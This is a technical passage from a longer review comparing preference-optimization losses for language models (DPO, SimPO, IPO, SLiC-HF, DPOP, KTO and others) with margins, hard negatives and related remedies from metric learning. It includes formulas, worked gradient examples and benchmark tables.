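MixDPO keeps the pull on the preferred response and drops the push on the rejected one, while Xuan and colleagues' repair for hard triplets does the reverse. As with MIO and InfoPO, the direction of each failure could explain the difference, because each repair removes the half of the update that causes the unwanted movement.

The gradient calculation for likelihood displacement supports this and also shows the drawback. In the earlier example, $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2 = 4$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$.

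| Update | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| SFT on the preferred response | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

SFT raises the log-probability of the preferred response, but it raises that of the rejected response even more. This doesn't matter for a tie, since both responses are acceptable, but if the rejected response contains a factual error, SFT could make the error more likely.

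It is doubtful, though, that MixDPO works by preventing displacement. Pang and colleagues say they use SFT for this reason, but their training curves track the loss, accuracy and reward gap, none of which reveals displacement. In their measurements, pairs with small rating gaps tend to have responses that are further apart in embedding space, while displacement is worst for pairs with similar hidden states. When they filtered out pairs by CHES score, which predicts displacement directly, the model did worse than with plain DPO.

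The arbitrary labels of tied pairs explain MixDPO's results better. On this reading, MixDPO corresponds to the treatment of false negatives in metric learning, which also stops pushing away an item that is as good as the positive. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which an SFT term prevented the damage from displacement, is stronger evidence that the direction of the failure matters.

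## Margins, fixed targets and terms that protect the preferred response

A developer who keeps all the pairs can still change the loss. Margins and fixed targets change how far apart the loss pushes the preferred and rejected responses. Other terms tie the preferred response's probability to a fixed level, regardless of the rejected response's probability. Metric learning has used both kinds of remedy.

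### What a margin prevents

A triplet margin stops a collapsed model from reaching zero loss. It also keeps the model learning from triplets that are barely in the right order and could easily flip with a new photo of the same birds.

DPO needs this protection less. A collapsed embedding corresponds to a model that gives every response the same implicit reward, which is how every DPO run starts. Training leaves this state immediately, whereas a collapsed embedding model tends to stay stuck.

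### Margins in SLiC-HF, SimPO and IPO

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the triplet loss almost unchanged, with log-probabilities in place of distances:

$$L_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \left[\delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]_+ - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)$$

The second term of the SLiC-HF loss is SFT on a good response $y_{\text{good}}$. The first term uses a margin $\delta$ of 1, so a pair drops out of it once the preferred response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that compares DPO's implicit rewards instead of log-probabilities. At $\beta = 0.1$ and the same margin, a pair drops out only once the log-probability gap between its two responses is 10 nats larger than under the reference model. Two losses called SLiC-HF can therefore stop separating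 a pair at very different points.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, put a constant margin $\gamma$ inside the logistic function:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which is closer to what determines the model's output. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5.

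IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logistic function with a squared distance to a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

$\Delta$ is the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, in either the model being trained or the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is for $\Delta$ to be 5 nats higher in the model being trained than in the reference model. The loss increases $\Delta$ for pairs below this target and decreases it for pairs above it.

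The next table shows the push on a pair of 100-token responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability. Each column is for one value of the current difference between their log-probabilities, in nats, and each row is scaled so that its first value is 1.

| Loss | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, $\delta = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −19 |
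| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DPO with a margin of 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

SLiC-HF pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart with constant strength until the gap between them reaches the margin, then stops. IPO's push weakens linearly as the gap grows, reaches zero at the target, and reverses beyond it. DPO's push fades gradually, and adding a margin of 1 shifts that fading to gaps 10 nats larger when β = 0.1. The word "margin" therefore describes opposite effects, since it sets the point where a hinge loss stops separating the responses but makes a logistic loss keep separating them for longer.

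SimPO's push continues after the gap exceeds $\gamma/\beta$, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes it as persisting until then. When the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$, the weight has fallen to one half, which is where DPO's weight begins. For the pair in the table, this happens at 50 nats.

IPO's effective target depends on the software. According to Yuan and colleagues, the TRL library averages log-probabilities over tokens when it computes this loss. A target of 5 is then a per-token target, which amounts to 500 nats in total for 100-token responses and puts practically no limit on the margin. This could be one reason why IPO's scores differ so much between papers.

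### A margin cannot choose which response moves

If a loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, its gradient is some number times $g_w - g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A margin changes only that number. In the earlier example, with squared norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5 for every 2.5 that the rejected one's falls, whatever the margin. With a logistic loss, a larger margin makes both fall further before the gradient becomes small. With IPO, both rise again if the difference exceeds its target, which limits the preferred response's fall but doesn't prevent it.

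Meng and colleagues found that a larger margin in SimPO raised the share of pairs ranked correctly but lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses. As the margin grew, the quality of the model's answers first improved and then got worse. By contrast, Mouiche and Bahi found that the likelihood of the preferred responses fell far less under IPO than under DPO.

SimPO's good scores don't show that its margin helps, because SimPO also drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. With the Mistral-7B base model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO, 11.8% for IPO and 10.9% for SLiC-HF. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested a constant margin by itself, by adding a margin of 1 to DPO and training Llama-3.2-3B with six random seeds. The length-adjusted win rate was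 11.74% both with and without the margin, and accuracy on test pairs was 71.18% with it and 71.15% without. However, a reward model scored the answers of the model trained with the margin higher in 54.9% of comparisons.

This goes against the inheritance view's prediction about margins and fits the mechanism view's.

### Margins that depend on the pair

A constant margin requires the same separation between a good answer and a dangerous one as between two good answers. An obvious refinement is to vary the margin, which is not new in preference tuning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that SLiC-HF's margin can be a constant or a difference in score.

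Chittepu and colleagues derive such margins without numerical ratings by asking people which of two preferences is stronger. If response A beats B by more than C beats D, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. They treat the margin as a constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by getting the weaker preference wrong. They also cap the margin and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these measures.

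The table compares the methods on Llama-3.2-3B. "Rating margin" uses the difference between UltraFeedback's scores as the margin. Random sampling compares random pairs of preferences, so strong preferences are more often the ones to be learned. Iterative sampling gives every preference an equal share.

| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Reward model's preference over DPO |
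|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.15 | 11.74 | – |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.18 | 11.74 | 54.9 |
| Rating margin | 71.85 | 12.40 | 61.3 |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 79.97 | 12.30 | 57.8 |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.09 | 14.24 | 62.4 |

Margins that reflect the strength of a preference therefore seem to help, while constant margins hardly do. The nine-point gain in accuracy probably comes from how often each pair appears, because the accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the comparisons between preferences with random labels. The iterative version also wrote worse answers than the random one, which suggests that ranking more pairs correctly is a poor goal if the extra pairs are near-ties.

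Researchers who set margins from the model's own reward gap disagree about which pairs should get larger margins. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, raise the margin for pairs with a wide gap and lower it for pairs with a narrow gap, whose labels they suspect are unreliable. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, do the opposite because they regard a narrow or reversed gap as a sign that the model still has something to learn. Researchers disagree about hard pairs in the same way when selecting training data.

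AMaPO compares each pair's gap $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the gaps in the batch:

$$\gamma = \max\left(\frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad \text{margin} = \begin{cases} \beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and $\beta$ is 3. A pair with a gap of −1 gets a margin of 8.2 and a weight of nearly 1. A pair with a gap of 0.9 gets a margin of 3.2 and a weight of 0.90, but at a gap of 1.1 the margin is zero and the weight is only 0.25. Both drop sharply at the batch average, so pairs just below it get a large weight even though the model ranks them correctly. If the average is negative, the formula as printed gives margins to the pairs above it, which is the reverse of what Deng, Feng and Lei intend.

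Both methods beat SimPO in their own papers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the margins of Sun and colleagues raised SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%. AMaPO beat SimPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points on four models. Two opposite rules can both help on different data, but one would also expect both to beat SimPO if much of the gain came from tuning. Deng, Feng and Lei write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, yet their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO on both Mistral models match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably copied the scores rather than rerunning the baselines.

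AMaPO's ablation gives mixed support to its reasoning. With the Llama-3 base model, the rule of giving no margin to well-ranked pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate from 22.3% to 26.3%. With the instruction-tuned model, dropping the rule raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 46.1% to 48.6% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.2 to 6.7.

### The argument that margins are necessary

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, make the strongest theoretical case for margins. Their proof considers a scorer that gives every response the same score, much like a collapsed embedding model, and a pair of near-synonyms that no model of the given type can separate by more than a tiny amount. On that pair, the constant scorer fails to put the preferred response first, yet its loss is almost the lowest possible. A loss close to the minimum therefore guarantees nothing about the ranking. They also prove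 that a loss with a margin comes with a better guarantee.

The assumption about near-synonyms is the weak point. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so in principle some language model can separate any two different responses by any amount. Mohri and Zhong themselves treat the scores of large models as practically unbounded when they recommend a margin as large as stable training permits. That recommendation also fits poorly with SimPO's results, where answers got worse when the margin became too large.

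The SA-DPO method scales the margin by the distance in meaning between the two responses, so responses that mean nearly the same thing get almost no margin. The table shows the share of UltraFeedback test pairs that Llama-3 8B ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different in meaning | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Similar in meaning | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
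| Most similar fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a separate model judged SA-DPO's answers better than DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. But an experiment on 100 pairs of near-synonyms undermines the explanation. The reward gap was about 6.3 for SA-DPO and 1.7 for DPO, so SA-DPO separated the synonyms much more. Mohri and Zhong instead focus on the loss, which reached 0.003 for SA-DPO and stalled at 0.17 for DPO. They take this as a sign that DPO creates false differences between synonyms and SA-DPO doesn't.

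### The constraint that the triplet loss gave up

The older contrastive loss limits each distance separately, so it penalizes both distances growing together. The triplet loss drops these separate limits, which makes it more flexible but leaves such growth unpenalized.

DPO made the same exchange, and the preferred response's probability went with it. To get it back, the loss has to treat the two responses differently. Yuan and colleagues write the update for a general loss with a weight $d_w$ on the preferred response and $d_l$ on the rejected one. With a learning rate of $\eta$,

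$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - d_l\, g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w\, g_w \cdot g_l - d_l \lVert g_l \rVert^2\right)$$

When the inner product is positive, the preferred response's probability stops falling once $d_w/d_l$ reaches $g_w \cdot g_l / \lVert g_w \rVert^2$. The rejected response's probability keeps falling as long as $d_w/d_l$ stays below $\lVert g_l \rVert^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$. These limits are the edges of the disentanglement band, which is 1.5 to 2.67 in the running example. The table applies them to several losses, with the changes in units of $\eta d_l$.

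| Loss | $d_w/d_l$ | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without a margin | 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.45 | −2.42 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.6 | 1.67 | +0.17 | −1.5 |
| DPOP, preferred response below its reference | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| DPO plus an SFT term, first step | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| DPO plus an SFT term, nearly saturated pair | 11 | +9.5 | +12.5 |
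| SimPO, rejected response twice as long | 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| SimPO, preferred response twice as long | 0.5 | −1.0 | −3.25 |

The two SimPO rows show that SimPO's averaging over tokens can determine which response's probability changes, but its margin can't. The averaging protects the preferred response only when that response is the shorter one.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest dividing each gradient by its own length, which makes $d_w/d_l$ equal to $\lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$. This ratio is 2 in the example, and it always lies between the two limits because the cosine of the angle between two gradients can't exceed 1.

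### Adding an SFT term, and DPOP

The simplest protection is to add $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, which increases $d_w$ by $\lambda$ and leaves $d_l$ alone. For DPO the ratio becomes

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the preferred response's gradient starts with twice the weight of the rejected one's, which suits the example. But the SFT term's weight stays constant while DPO's shrinks as the reward gap grows. If the gradients themselves don't change, the rejected response starts to gain probability once the gap passes 0.85. Beyond 1.95, it gains more than the preferred response, and the gap shrinks. An SFT term therefore also limits separation, although it sets no target for the gap.

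DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more selective. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, it subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]_+\right)$$

The penalty applies only when the preferred response is less probable than it was under the reference model. The ratio is then $1 + \lambda/\beta$, and otherwise 1, as in DPO. The ratio doesn't grow as the pair saturates, so DPOP is less likely to pull the rejected response up. But the penalty doesn't help raise a preferred response above its starting probability.

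Yuan and colleagues compared nine losses on Reddit summaries. The preferred summary steadily gained probability under SLiC-HF, CPO, RRHF and DPOP, which all have a term that protects the preferred response, but lost probability under DPO. SPPO, which fits each response to its own target, raised the probability of the preferred summary and lowered that of the rejected one.

An SFT term can't replace the comparison between responses. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a ranking model preferred a 770-million-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones.

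| Training | Win rate | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.96 | 23.6 |
| More SFT, on preferred summaries | 51.65 | 31.2 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.43 | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF on recorded preferences | 82.92 | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on ranked samples from the model | 86.21 | 38.0 |

In a test on 100 posts, people agreed with the ranking model and chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best of four 73% of the time. But the SFT term didn't keep the model's behaviour stable during training on recorded preferences. The summaries kept getting longer while the loss fell, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to decide when to stop training.

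The SFT term also raises the probability of preferred responses that aren't very good. Meng and colleagues found that CPO, which is DPO without a reference model and with an SFT term, scored 9.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the Mistral-7B base model, 5.3 points below DPO. With the instruction-tuned model, which trained on its own responses, CPO had the best Arena-Hard score of the ten methods, at 22.6% against DPO's 16.3%. Because CPO also drops the reference model, it is hard to say how much of these differences is due to the SFT term. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, an SFT term prevented the damage, though filtering the pairs worked better.

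### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, protects the preferred response by weakening the push on the rejected one. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1, so the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is $1/f$. They prove that, compared with a DPO step, this changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$, and changes a smoothed measure of how well the model ranks the pair by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2)$. For most UltraFeedback pairs, the first change is positive and the second negative, so the preferred response ends up more likely than after a DPO step, but the model ranks the pair less well.

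A factor of 0.95 hardly changes a single step, as the table of ratios shows, but it had a large effect over a whole run. Perplexity on the preferred test responses, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability, was 4.5 with this factor and 19.0 with DPO. This is probably because DPO-Shift penalizes a joint fall in the probabilities of both responses. If both lose 100 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss stays the same, while DPO-Shift's gap shrinks by 0.5. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues set the factor to 1.05, which rewards a joint fall, Llama-3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

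It is less certain that DPO-Shift improves the model's answers. Its best MT-Bench score was 6.74 with Llama-3 8B, against 6.51 for DPO, and 7.04 with Qwen2-7B, against 6.88. Each is the best of 16 settings, of which only seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when the factor was close to 1, but the judge was shown the preferred response and gave credit for closeness to it, which favours a method that makes that response more probable.

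### Scoring each response on its own

NCA, Cal-DPO and KTO give each response its own target or threshold. The pairwise version of NCA, which has the same formula as MIO, starts with equal weights on the two responses, so its first step has the same direction as DPO's. It begins to protect the preferred response once the probabilities fall. At $\beta = 0.1$, when the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 1 nat and that of the rejected one by 5, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1.52, just enough to stop the preferred response from falling in the example.

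*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends NCA when the preferred response loses probability under DPO, and advises a small $\beta$, such as 0.01, to strengthen the absolute term. But by the formula, a small $\beta$ delays the protection. After the same losses of 1 and 5 nats, the ratio at $\beta = 0.01$ is only 1.04.

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each response's reward towards a fixed value. Mouiche and Bahi found that it reversed the fall in the preferred response's probability, but that the preferred response's margin over the rejected one grew only about half as much as under DPO.

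KTO, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs no pairs at all, only responses that somebody has marked as good or bad. Applied to a preferred and a rejected response, its loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = -\lambda_w\, \sigma(\hat r_w - z) - \lambda_l\, \sigma(z - \hat r_l)$$

where $z$ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. (Meng and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, which would train the model to raise the rejected response.) The pull on a preferred response is strongest when its reward is near $z$ and fades on both sides. At 3 below $z$ it is down to 18% of its maximum, so a preferred response that has fallen a long way gets little help. This makes KTO tolerant of wrong labels but a weak protection against displacement.

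In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trace DPO's problem to an incomplete term in its loss. They split the loss over all possible pairs into two parts. One raises or lowers each response according to how often people prefer it. The other pulls the reward gap of every pair towards zero. In practice DPO computes this second part only for the recorded pairs, so the loss doesn't penalise both responses in a pair becoming less likely together. Their method, PRO, treats all responses outside the dataset as a single response and includes it in the second part. If two responses fall from 1% to 0.1% each, the rest rises from 98% to 99.8%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap between each of the two and the rest is then about 0.23, which the loss penalises.

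In their tests with Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, DPO's answers got much longer during training and its win rate dropped, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. KTO was not immune: its answers grew from 114 to 236 in average length and its win rate fell by 6.6%. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, each method at its best $\beta$ gave these results:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval |
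|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO, on pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. KTO and NCA scored about a point lower on AlpacaEval 2 but clearly higher on the other two benchmarks.

### Which remedies came from metric learning

| Remedy | Closest counterpart in metric learning | Relation |
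|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF's hinge | Triplet loss | Reinvented |
| SimPO's margin, SA-DPO | Fixed and adaptive triplet margins | Common ancestor |
| IPO | Triplet margin | Only looks similar |
| Preference over preferences | Adaptive triplet margins | Partly borrowed |
| AMaPO | Training on hard triplets | Reinvented |
| DPOP, Cal-DPO | Separate limits in the contrastive loss | Reinvented |
| DPO-Shift | Discounted distance to the negative | Reinvented |
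| NCA, KTO | Separate limits in the contrastive loss | Only look similar |
| SFT term | Pull on positive pairs | Only looks similar |

Direct borrowing from metric learning is rare. Chittepu and colleagues cite adaptive triplet losses and face-recognition losses as precedents, but their method of collecting margins comes from decision analysis. Meng and colleagues took SimPO's margin from the theory of classifiers and mention that statisticians who use the Bradley–Terry model call the same constant a home advantage. Mohri and Zhong credit support vector machines, older classifiers that also separate classes by a margin.

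SLiC-HF is the preference-tuning method closest to metric learning. The original SLiC, from 2022, ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text, which served as an anchor. Some versions measured this similarity by the distance between embeddings. In 2023, An and colleagues multiplied the distance to the negative by a constant below one in their work on robots, and DPO-Shift repeats this technique for language models. DPOP's penalty has the same form as the contrastive loss's limit on positive pairs, with the reference model's probability as the threshold.

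IPO pulls a pair back together if the gap between its two responses exceeds the target, whereas the triplet loss has no further effect on a triplet that meets the margin. NCA comes from noise contrastive estimation, and KTO comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses.

The SFT term resembles the contrastive loss's pull on positive pairs, but it can be used alone without the same risk of collapse. An embedding model trained only on positive pairs could minimize its loss by mapping every input to the same point. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so training it only on preferred responses still lowers the probability of some other responses.

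## More negatives and freshly sampled responses

Margins and protective terms change the loss but not the training data. Metric learning also has two remedies that change the negatives: comparing each anchor with many negatives at once, and using the current model to choose them. Preference tuning has versions of both. In chat models, sampling responses from the current model seems to help more than adding rejected responses, but it doesn't reliably stop good answers from losing probability.

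### Many negatives per anchor

A triplet compares a wren with one other species, so an update that moves it away from a sparrow can leave it right next to a robin. Sohn (2016), in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective*, compared each anchor with negatives from many classes in one update. The N-pair loss is

$$L_{\text{N-pair}} = \ln\left(1 + \sum_i e^{S_{an_i} - S_{ap}}\right)$$

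With a single negative this is the logistic triplet loss, and dividing the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ turns it into InfoNCE.

Sohn built the batches so that the negatives add almost no computation. With 72 classes, a batch contains two photos from each class, one as an anchor and the other as its positive. Each anchor uses the positives of the other 71 anchors as its negatives, so the model has to embed only 144 photos. Collecting a separate set of negatives for every anchor would take 5,256.

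The table compares networks trained with batches of 144 photos. Recognition is the percentage of test photos that the network assigned to the right class. In the harder test, the positive had to be closer to the anchor than each of 71 negatives.

| Training | Cars, recognition | Cars, 71 negatives | Flowers, recognition | Flowers, 71 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets | 70.2 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
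| Triplets from hard classes | 83.2 | 65.1 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| 71 negatives, separate losses | 86.8 | 73.1 | 84.1 | 87.4 |
| 71 negatives, N-pair loss | 88.4 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 88.6 |

Going from one negative to 71 raised car recognition by almost 17 points, and putting them all in one loss added only another 1.5. Choosing negatives from hard classes added 13 points with one negative per anchor, so well-chosen negatives can replace many random ones.

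### Hard negatives and temperature

The N-pair loss and InfoNCE also do some choosing of their own. The gradient for the anchor's vector, as *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* writes it, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_a} = -\frac{W}{\tau}\left(f_p - \sum_i q_i f_{n_i}\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{S_{an_i}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{an_j}/\tau}}$$

$W$ is the total probability that the softmax gives to the negatives, and it shrinks as the positive's probability rises. The shares $q_i$ sum to one and divide the push among the negatives. Suppose the anchor is a wren whose positive has a similarity of 0.7.

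| Negative | Similarity | Share at $\tau = 1$ | Share at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.8 | 42% | 88% |
| Robin | 0.6 | 35% | 12% |
| Duck | 0.2 | 23% | 0.2% |

$W$ is about three quarters at both temperatures. At the lower temperature, nearly all of the push goes to the sparrow, the only bird the model ranks above the positive.

As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative affects the loss, which becomes a triplet loss with no margin. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* reports that extremely low temperatures badly hurt performance. In the same paper, a loss that pushes all negatives equally did much worse than the ordinary loss, but became competitive once the training loop explicitly picked hard negatives. The softmax therefore seems to emphasize hard negatives much as explicit mining does.

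Online mining means picking negatives by their current embeddings, as semi-hard mining does within a batch. Sohn's version embeds one or two photos from each of many classes, starts with a random class, and keeps adding the class that the model confuses most with those already chosen. Current embeddings matter because a list of hard negatives goes out of date as the model trains. A sparrow photo that the model embedded near wrens a few thousand updates ago may be an easy negative now.

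### Several rejected responses

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, put several rejected responses into the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w} + \sum_i e^{\hat r_i}}$$

This is InfoNCE with implicit rewards in place of similarities, and it reduces to DPO when there is one rejected response. Among related methods, *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) trains the model to match a distribution of human preferences over the responses, and *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) allows several preferred responses as well. *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (2024) averages the rejected responses' rewards instead of using a softmax.

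Chen, Tan and colleagues say that S-DPO mines hard negatives, because it pushes down each rejected response in proportion to $e^{\hat r_i}$. But every implicit reward starts at zero, so at the first step three rejected responses each get a third of the push, even if one is a plausible mistake and another is gibberish. Later, the response that has lost the least probability gets the largest share. If their log-probabilities have fallen by 5, 20 and 40 at $\beta = 0.1$, the shares are 80%, 18% and 2%. This weighting reduces the push on responses that training has already made much less likely, but it doesn't find the wrong answers that the model is most likely to give.

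Extra rejected responses could also reduce gradient entanglement. In the running example, the preferred response's gradient has a squared norm of 1 and an inner product of 1.5 with the rejected response's gradient, so the preferred response loses 0.5. Adding two rejected responses with inner products of 0.3 lowers the average inner product to 0.7, so the preferred response gains 0.3. This doesn't help if all the rejected responses resemble the preferred one.

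Chen, Tan and colleagues tested S-DPO on recommendation, where a language model picks from a list of candidates the item a user chose next. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | One negative | Three, as separate DPO pairs | Three, S-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| MovieLens (films) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 52.6 |
| Goodreads (books) | 63.8 | 66.3 | 66.6 |

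The gains are modest. The language models' scores on MovieLens are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests 95 test cases, so the biggest gain from the softmax may be three cases. On LastFM, accuracy kept improving up to 15 negatives, the largest number tested. The preferred item's reward also rose more steadily than under DPO, as expected if extra negatives dilute entanglement.

In chat models, using more responses per prompt seems to make even less difference. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, varied the number of responses per prompt in a controlled experiment and found it mattered little. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, sampled one to seven responses per prompt and formed pairs from them. The length-adjusted win rate varied by at most 2.1 points.

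Recommendation is closer to metric learning than chat is. Any film the user didn't choose can serve as a negative without anyone judging it, and each negative is a different film. But several answers to one chat prompt, especially from one model, may share most of their content.

### Why a batch can't share its rejected responses

Sohn's trick works because a sparrow's embedding is the same whichever bird is the anchor. But a response's log-probability depends on the prompt, so reusing a rejected response for another prompt requires another pass through the language model.

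Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, avoid the extra passes with an approximation. They take the log-probability that the model gave an item for one user and reuse it in the loss for another user with similar tastes. They use a small recommendation model to identify similar users, since a score computed for a science fiction fan is a poor estimate for someone who likes romantic comedies. Together with margins that vary by item, this improved recommendation performance by 13%.

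The borrowed score was computed for the first user's prompt, so if gradients flow through it, the second user's loss lowers the item's probability for the first user, which is not quite what the N-pair loss does. Ding and colleagues also warn that using many negatives brings in false ones, such as films the user would have liked but never came across.

### Sampling pairs from the current model

The closest counterpart to online mining is to sample the rejected responses from the current model. *Mult-DPO* (2026) does this for recommendation, drawing new negatives from the current model's probabilities at the start of every epoch, at a temperature of 0.1 so that likely items dominate. These harder negatives improved test results.

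With open-ended text, the model has to write new responses. Unlike mined photos, which already have species labels, these responses have no labels until a person or another model compares them with others. In online DPO, the model writes a pair of responses for each training batch, and an annotator, usually another model, picks the better one. In each round of iterative DPO, the model answers a large set of prompts, the annotator rates the answers, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

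Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared training on fresh and fixed responses under controlled conditions. They started from Llama 3 models after SFT and used one reward model both to label the training data and to score the results. The fixed responses also came from the SFT model, so the comparison tests how recent the samples are rather than their source. The 70-billion-parameter model beat its SFT version in 85.5% of comparisons after training on fresh responses and in 81.0% after training on fixed ones.

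According to the review by Tsai and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that better data coverage or quality alone couldn't explain the advantage of online training. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that refreshing the responses only every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them constantly, and much better than using fixed data.

Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of DNO, a variant of iterative DPO. In each round, the model answers new prompts, GPT-4o adds its own answer and rates all the answers, and the model trains only on pairs with a large enough difference in rating. The model from the start of the round becomes the reference, which resets every reward gap to zero. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. These are single runs, and GPT-4o also judged the final answers, which probably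 inflates the win rates of models trained on its ratings.

Their ablations suggest that fresh samples work better alongside other data. Scores dropped by 6 to 10 points when they left out GPT-4o's answers, and by a similar amount when they left out pairs from earlier rounds. Scores also dropped when only GPT-4o's answers could count as preferred, which excludes cases where the model's own answer was better.

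### What fresh samples should change

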